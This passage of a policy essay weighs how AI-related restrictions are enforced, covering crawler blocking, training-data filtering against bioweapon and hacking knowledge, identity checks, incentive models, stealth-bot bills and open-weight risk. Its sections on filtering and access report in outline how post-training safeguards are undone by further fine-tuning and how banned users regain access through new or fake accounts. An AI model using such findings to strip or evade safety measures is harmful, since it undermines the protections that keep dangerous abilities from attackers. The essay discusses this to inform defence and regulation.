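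A fixed price for each fetch also doesn't reflect how the page will be used. If a newspaper charges one cent, an AI company pays that cent whether it uses the article to answer a single question or keeps it for training every future model. The newspaper could charge more for training, but it would have to trust the company to state its purpose honestly.

### What publishers lose by refusing

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) is the source of the earlier estimate that publishers lost about 7% of their weekly visits after refusing AI crawlers. "Blocking" in the study means a robots.txt ban rather than a network block. Zhao and Berman followed 30 newspaper websites, 24 of which eventually added a ban, and compared traffic at each site that added one with traffic at sites that hadn't yet. They then repeated the analysis with two other sources of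 traffic data.

All three sources showed a loss of 6% to 7% within six weeks, but these estimates were very uncertain. The confidence interval ran from a 1% loss to a 13% loss, approximately, in the main data, and from a 14% loss to a 2% gain in a panel that recorded only human browsing. The estimated effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Among the 500 largest news sites, the loss was concentrated in the top 50, and sites ranked 101 to 500 showed no loss.

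Zhao and Berman checked several other explanations. Falling traffic didn't predict which publishers would add a ban, and 19 of the 24 sites changed nothing else in their robots.txt files at the time. They suggest that chatbots mentioned these publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. The timing makes this explanation hard to accept in full. A ban on a training crawler can't remove a newspaper from a model that has already learned from it, and developers take months to train the next one. A fall within six weeks would have to come mostly from live fetching, but chatbots were sending publishers few readers then.

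The data for the main analysis also end before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. Blocking AI bots could reduce publishers' traffic more now that more people get their news through AI, or less if those people no longer click on links. Reuters told Digiday that its traffic hadn't fallen since it adopted an allowlist, but it had first studied the bots visiting its site for two years, and it still admits those that bring readers. At a Digiday event, a publishing executive said the company's search team had asked colleagues not to block AI bots because the bots were starting to send visitors.

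### Who else gets shut out

Broad blocks catch many bots unrelated to AI. People Inc. blocks more than 30,000 user agents, while Known Agents tracks just over 2,000 AI-related bots. Some of the others are probably uncatalogued scrapers, but an allowlist also excludes a student's research crawler or a small search engine unless the publisher adds it. Liu and colleagues ran into this when 15% of the sites they wanted to study blocked their software. Research on how websites treat bots becomes less complete as blocking spreads.

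Archives are also losing access. Deck links to a May 2026 Nieman Lab report that more than 340 local news outlets were limiting what the Internet Archive could collect. A publisher may worry that AI companies will take its articles from the archive instead. But if the publisher later rewrites a story or shuts down, the public may have no copy of the original.

The open web may get worse for everyone who still depends on it. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites estimates that about 25% of the thousand most popular sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. In its economic model, the best publishers close first and the quality of what remains open declines. The estimates support the model only loosely, because popularity isn't the same as quality. If the model is right, the largest AI companies can license replacements for what they lose, but university researchers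 and small developers mostly can't.

Website owners also come to depend on a few companies to decide which bots are acceptable. Cloudflare served about a fifth of the top 10,000 sites in October 2024. It didn't publish the list of AI crawlers that its one-click setting blocked, so Liu and colleagues tested hundreds of names on their own site and found 17 that were blocked. An owner who turned the setting on could easily have believed that it stopped every AI crawler. Cloudflare also decides which bots count as verified and runs a system for charging bots, so a new search company might need its approval to reach much of the web.

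Technical barriers also slightly inconvenience human readers. A system that detects programs disguised as human visitors has to check everyone's browser, and it will sometimes show a real person a puzzle or an error page.

### Gated downloads and filtered training data

Some developers of open-weight models make people fill in a form before downloading the files, for example to give their name and affiliation or accept a licence. This keeps out casual users and records who received the files, but a single recipient can share them with everyone else. Meta's first LLaMA model spread this way in 2023.

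A more durable barrier is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), some on ordinary data and some on data they had filtered in up to two steps:

1. A keyword search flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. It passed more than 90% of the documents.
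2. A classifier read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second step and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the main dataset. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did no better than guessing on one of two tests about hazardous biology. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

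They then trained the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text to teach them the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 training steps. Developers more often add safeguards after a model has learned the dangerous material, and further training can usually undo these within a few hundred steps. Even harmless training on encyclopaedia articles quickly weakened the leading safeguard of that kind, but it didn't restore the filtered knowledge. This matters for open-weight models because many companies retrain them for innocent reasons and could remove a safeguard by accident.

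The result has limits. Each retraining attempt took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a well-funded laboratory could do. The tests covered factual knowledge, not the practical skill of making anything. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with a second safeguard gave better protection, but none of their defences withstood the strongest attack they tried.

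### Why filtering did less for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar at a much larger scale in October 2026, before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It then measured how often the model could exploit real software flaws. The scores come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

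| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without filtering, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

One likely reason for the small effect is that Moonshot AI filtered the data too late to remove what K3 had already learned. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further training, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company removed data in the later stages. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began.

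The subject may also matter. Facts about viruses appear mostly in specialised documents, which a filter can find. But exploiting a software flaw draws on the same skills as fixing one, so a developer who wanted a much lower score might have to accept a worse programming assistant. No published experiment separates these two explanations. Model size could also have made a difference, since K3 is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

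Moonshot's stated goal was only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to just below it. But that goal allows open models to become steadily more dangerous as long as each one stays slightly behind the leader. The 81% also applies to the model as Moonshot released it, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train it further.

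Outside testers can help only if they see a model early enough. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) when K3 was available as a service but its weights were still due for release. Moonshot had left 11 days between launching the service and the planned release of the weights, which is little time to act on a worrying result.

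### Identity checks and tiered access

The provider of a hosted model can change its barriers at any time and set different ones for different customers. With tiered access, everyone gets the ordinary service, and the provider checks people more carefully before giving them access to riskier abilities. Anthropic, for example, loosens its safeguards for approved security professionals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using filtering to create tiered access. The provider could train a model without hazardous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users.

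An identity check makes a ban apply to a person rather than an account. The Tumbler Ridge killer got back onto ChatGPT by opening a second account, and proxy services have used thousands of fake accounts to reach Claude. A reliable check would make both harder. It wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen account whose real owner had passed the check, or from switching to a provider that doesn't check identity.

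The main drawback is the loss of privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics, and an identity check lets the provider attach a legal name to those conversations. A thief, a court or a government could then obtain both. Some people with good reason to be cautious, such as whistleblowers and dissidents, may stop using the service.

Tiered access reduces the loss of privacy from identity checks by checking fewer people. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 20,000 want advanced hacking tools to test their own systems. If it checks only those who want the tools, it collects 20,000 identity documents instead of a million.

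The provider still has to decide who qualifies for the higher tier. An employee of a large security company can easily show why they need it, while a self-taught researcher who finds flaws in their spare time may have no employer to vouch for them. A strict check therefore gives the best defensive tools to organisations that already have the most protection, and a lenient one admits more people who lie about their purpose.

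## Which restrictions need hard enforcement?

Bans on helping with biological attacks and major cyberattacks most need hard enforcement, because a single violation could do irreversible damage. Rules about attribution and crawling speed can rely mostly on norms, since each violation does little harm and is usually easy to fix. Training opt-outs, dataset terms and limits on surveillance fall in between, and need legal backing and outside inspection more than technical barriers.

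### When does it pay to comply?

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking a rule as an ordinary choice. A person does it if they expect to gain more than they would by spending their time and money on something else. Becker defined the expected utility of an offence as:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed as money, Y is the income from the offence (including any psychological reward), and U converts money into utility. For someone who cares only about the average result in money, this reduces to Y − pf. Companies also care about their reputation, so a party has reason to comply with an AI restriction when:

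chance of detection × penalty + expected loss of reputation > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a data vendor could earn $10,000 by scraping a news site that has closed its pages to bots. If the site catches it, the vendor will pay $100,000 in damages and lose customers worth $40,000. With a 5% chance of detection, its expected loss is $7,000, so scraping is profitable. At 10%, the expected loss rises to $14,000, which is more than the vendor would earn.

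Doubling the damages while leaving detection at 5% would also work in theory, because it would raise the expected loss to $12,000. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think the probability of punishment matters more than its size. A small vendor might also go bankrupt long before paying $200,000, in which case the second $100,000 would add no deterrence.

The model fits much of the evidence on crawlers. OpenAI and Anthropic run training crawlers under their own names, and customers, lawyers and journalists watch both companies. Those crawlers mostly obeyed complete bans. An anonymous scraper has no reputation to lose and little chance of being caught. Someone running downloaded weights at home is even harder to detect, so a licence could carry an enormous penalty and still have little effect.

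Becker also asked "how many offenses should be permitted". Catching offenders costs money, so the best level of enforcement minimises the losses from violations plus the money spent on enforcement. A website that pays $500 a month to prevent $50 of unwanted traffic is worse off.

### When shared rules hold without outside force

In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Ostrom (2000) reviewed experiments in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a shared fund. A purely selfish player would pay nothing, but people typically put in 40% to 60% of their money in the first round. Ostrom explained this partly by "conditional cooperators", who follow a rule as long as enough others do. Contributions then tend to fall as these people see others cheating, unless group members can talk to each other or punish cheats.

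Ostrom also studied irrigation systems, fisheries and other shared resources that their users had managed for generations. The successful groups knew who belonged and shared benefits roughly in proportion to costs. Members helped write the rules, the monitors answered to them, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences.

Robots.txt now fails to meet several of these conditions. Anyone can start a crawler, so the group has no clear membership. Publishers pay for the traffic, while AI companies get most of the benefit. Monitoring is better, since site owners can read their own logs, but most have no penalty milder than blocking a bot or suing its operator. AI companies have also brought rapid migration and rapid changes in technology to the web, both of which Ostrom lists among the threats to self-organised groups.

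Adding a law doesn't necessarily help. Ostrom warned that "the worst of all worlds" may be one in which outside authorities impose rules but monitor them weakly. The rules discourage people from developing their own norm, and the low risk of detection tempts some to cheat. In an experiment in three Colombian villages, people cooperated less under imperfectly enforced outside rules than when they could talk face to face. A legislature that banned disguised crawlers but gave nobody the means to find them could repeat this mistake. The comparison is loose, though, because a large company's lawyers may tell it to obey even a poorly enforced law, and crawler operators never had the close contact that made talking effective in the experiments.

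### How harm adds up

The value of a high compliance rate depends on how much harm each violation does. If a site asks crawlers to avoid 1,000 large files and they avoid 950, the request prevents about 95% of the unwanted traffic, and the owner may reasonably ignore the rest.

Now suppose that one violation is enough to cause the harm. If 20 parties each comply with probability 0.95, and their choices are independent, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one violation is therefore 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The figures for other cases are:

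| Probability that each party complies | At least one violation among 20 | At least one among 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 95% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |

Independence means that knowing one party's choice doesn't help predict the others'. If all 20 always acted alike, the chance of any violation would be only 5%, but a violation would involve all 20. They could act alike if they all relied on the same faulty safeguard.

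Norms are less effective when a customer needs only one supplier, because it can ask each of the 20 until one agrees. Even if 19 refused, a compliance rate of 95%, the customer would still get what it wanted. A defence ministry looking for a model without surveillance limits is in roughly this position.

A violation also doesn't always cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill. If only one violation in 100 led to a disaster, the risk from the 20 independent parties would fall from 64% to about 1%. That is still a high risk for an event that could kill thousands of people, and the parties may face the same choice again next year.

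Becker thought it plausible that each additional offence does more harm than the one before. That fits web crawling, because a server can absorb some extra requests before it slows down. But when a dangerous model's weights leak, the first public copy does most of the damage, so punishing later offenders can't make up for failing to stop the first.

### Five tests for seven rules

Even one violation may be too many if the harm would be severe or hard to reverse. Norms are more likely to hold when violations are easy to see and few parties are able to commit them. The more a barrier would hinder people with lawful purposes, the narrower it should be.

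| Rule | Severity | Reversible? | Who would notice? | Who could break it? | Cost of a barrier to lawful use | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl delays | Low: slow pages, higher bills | Yes | The site's owner | Anyone with a script | Low: speed limits affect few readers | A norm, with a speed limit as backup |
| Training opt-outs | Moderate: lost income and control | Rarely, after training | The owner may see the fetching but not the training | Anyone who crawls or buys data | High for search, archives and research | Legal backing and audits; barriers for owners who sell access |
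| Non-commercial data terms | Low to moderate: mostly unpaid fees | Usually, by paying | Few people outside the company | Anyone with a copy | High for students and researchers | Legal backing and accurate labels |
| Attribution | Usually low | Yes, by adding the credit | Anyone who recognises the source | Anyone who reuses the work | High: closing access also stops people who give credit | A norm, with software that keeps notices attached |
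| Distillation bans | Mostly commercial, but high if dangerous abilities spread | No | The provider, in part | Developers able to train a model | Moderate: identity checks and hidden reasoning | Barriers against fraud and around the most capable models; contracts for the rest |
| Surveillance limits | High | Not for people already harmed | Very few people | Government agencies, with any willing supplier | Moderate: could block lawful intelligence work | A statute and independent inspection, with technical limits in support |
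| Bans on help with biological or cyber attacks | Extreme at worst | Often not | The provider, for some hosted use; almost nobody, for private use | Potentially millions of users | Moderate: blocks some scientists and security staff | Hard enforcement, before release for open weights |

Violating a crawl delay does little harm, but crawl delays still get a technical backup because one is so easy to add. Surveillance limits rely mainly on a statute, even though violations do severe harm, because the government could switch off a technical barrier in a system it runs.

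The last row combines cyberattacks and pandemics, which pose different risks. Victims of a cyberattack can often restore their systems from backups, and defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so a broad ban would seriously harm security work. The harm from a pandemic can't be reversed in this way, and few people need detailed help making a pathogen more dangerous. The case for hard enforcement is therefore stronger in biology, while in cybersecurity it applies mainly to the most destructive abilities.

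The severity ratings are also judgements. An illustrator who thinks training on their work without consent is a serious wrong, regardless of lost income, would rate ignoring an opt-out as more severe and could reasonably want a technical barrier there too. But someone who thinks training is ordinary learning may see little harm in ignoring an opt-out. Better measurements of compliance wouldn't settle that disagreement.

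### Publishers want the law to unmask bots

Many publishers already use technical barriers, but they also want legislation. Danielle Coffey, who leads the American trade body News/Media Alliance, argues that "existing technical tools simply aren't enough" against bots that disguise their identity. Some scraper operators route requests through devices in people's homes, so their traffic looks like it comes from ordinary readers.

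Her organisation supports the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026). The bill defines a stealth bot as one that visits a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose, such as search indexing or AI training. It would make two things illegal:

- using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a site's technical or commercial operation
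- intentionally disguising a bot as a human for use with generative AI.

Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could sue for damages. More than 300 news executives travelled to Washington in September to lobby for it (Stan, 2026, *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*). Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced it in the Senate in November with the support of 131 organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*.

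The bill doesn't require anyone to obey robots.txt. A crawler that gave its real name, stated that it was collecting training data and then fetched every disallowed page would not be a stealth bot. In the incentive model, the bill would raise the chance of detection and leave the penalty for ignoring an opt-out to copyright law. It would also make network blocks work better, since a crawler that gives its real name is much easier to block.

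### Open-web advocates fear enclosure

New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2026, limited to crawlers that visit news sites. A group of 18 civil society organisations asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. One of them, the digital rights group EFF, points out that journalists sometimes have to hide what their software is. The Markup, a non-profit news site, used crawlers that identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers to study whether Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. Amazon could have blocked an honestly labelled crawler or shown it different results.

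The Internet Archive (2026) raises a related objection. It says AI companies' aggressive bots strain its servers too, but it blames excessive scraping rather than anonymity. If archives and researchers must identify themselves, a website can block them along with everyone else. The technology industry group NetChoice warns in its *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026) that the bill's broad definitions would cover search indexing and security scans.

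EFF argues that identifying crawlers won't relieve overloaded servers and prefers narrow technical solutions. It is right that an anonymous crawler does no harm to a server if it keeps its request rate low. But a site can limit a crawler's speed only if it can tell which requests come from that crawler, which is very hard when the operator uses thousands of household IP addresses. A law against disguising crawlers this way would address much of the publishers' complaint.

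The federal bill comes closer to this than New York's, because its ban on posing as a human covers only uses connected with generative AI. That ban would not cover The Markup's investigation, but the other part of the bill might, since Amazon could say that a damaging article burdened its "commercial operation". An exemption for journalism, archiving and research would remove the doubt, although it would also give scrapers a reason to call themselves researchers.

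### How much does an open model add?

The dispute over open-weight models is about marginal risk, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If that is the test, a model that gives harmful advice about pathogens needs no special barrier when any search engine gives the same advice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise calls the added risk minimal when a model only offers abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

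OpenAI applied this reasoning to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Because a developer can do little after release, it put extra emphasis on how much the model would add to the malicious capabilities that existing technology already provides. It compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and the leading Chinese open models did about as well.

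OpenAI used the version of o3 without refusals as its baseline, to represent the most that an attacker could get by tricking the ordinary version. Few attackers would do that well, so comparing an open model with this baseline makes the open model's added risk look smaller. A provider can also improve a closed model's safeguards later or withdraw the model, while an open model stays available. A fair baseline would include only what attackers can actually get now and will probably still be able to get in a few years.

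The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small additions can also accumulate. If ten successive releases each improved on the best available open model by 3%, every developer could call its own contribution minor, yet the tenth model would be 34% more capable than the best open model before the first release. Marginal risk is a sensible test for a company deciding about one release, but a government also needs a fixed limit on total risk, which no developer can justify exceeding by pointing to its competitors.

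The added risk from open models is also hard to measure. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), citing earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, describes both the extra risk from open models and the eventual effectiveness of their safeguards as unclear. This uncertainty is a stronger reason to withhold a model that might pose biological dangers than an ordinary one, because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't recall a released one.

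### Audits, disclosure, liability and purchasing rules

Governments and customers can also change the incentives without technical enforcement. Audits and disclosure duties make violations more likely to be detected, liability raises the penalty for them, and purchasing rules make compliance profitable.

**Audits** suit rules that companies can break without the public noticing. An independent auditor could compare a sample of a developer's training records with the opt-outs in force when the developer collected the pages. In September 2026, California adopted a law that uses audits for a different problem. It requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient,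 so the regulator should have some say in who is appointed.

**Disclosure duties** are cheaper, but they can be hard to write. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, doubt that a user agent could hold all the information New York's crawler bill requires. They also find it unclear what counts as one violation, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. A company that secretly scraped ten news sites for 30 days could owe up to $450,000 if that counted as one violation, or $4.5 million if each site counted separately. The bill was still awaiting Governor Hochul's signature in mid-October.

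Free-speech law also limits mandatory disclosure in the United States. In November, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users about inaccurate answers. She wrote that it took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and might be unconstitutional, partly because it covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual (Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Requiring crawler operators to identify themselves may be easier to defend because the disclosure is narrower and purely factual, although EFF and its allies object to that on free-expression grounds too.

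Liability works best when someone can identify the harm and the defendant can pay for it. New York's chatbot law, enacted in October, lets the state attorney general sue developers whose companion chatbots behave in prohibited ways with children. Levy reports that the penalties could include damages, destroying data and shutting the chatbot down. A shutdown works only on a hosted service.

**Purchasing rules** don't require a new offence. A hospital or a city could refuse to buy a model unless its developer lists the training datasets and their licences, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep the notices they now lose. Buyers can also use this power against restrictions, as Hegseth did with his order requiring "any lawful use". The rules affect only companies that want to sell to the buyer, though a large AI company could impose the same requirement on the vendors that sell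 it scraped pages.

None of the four is enough where one violation could be catastrophic. No developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and an audit comes too late if it finds a problem after the weights are public. Auditing earlier can fix part of this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive pre-release evaluation and a third-party audit for any open model more capable than the best closed ones. A law could go further and forbid publication until the model passes. It could also apply the same rule to a less capable model whose biological or cyber abilities cross a fixed limit.
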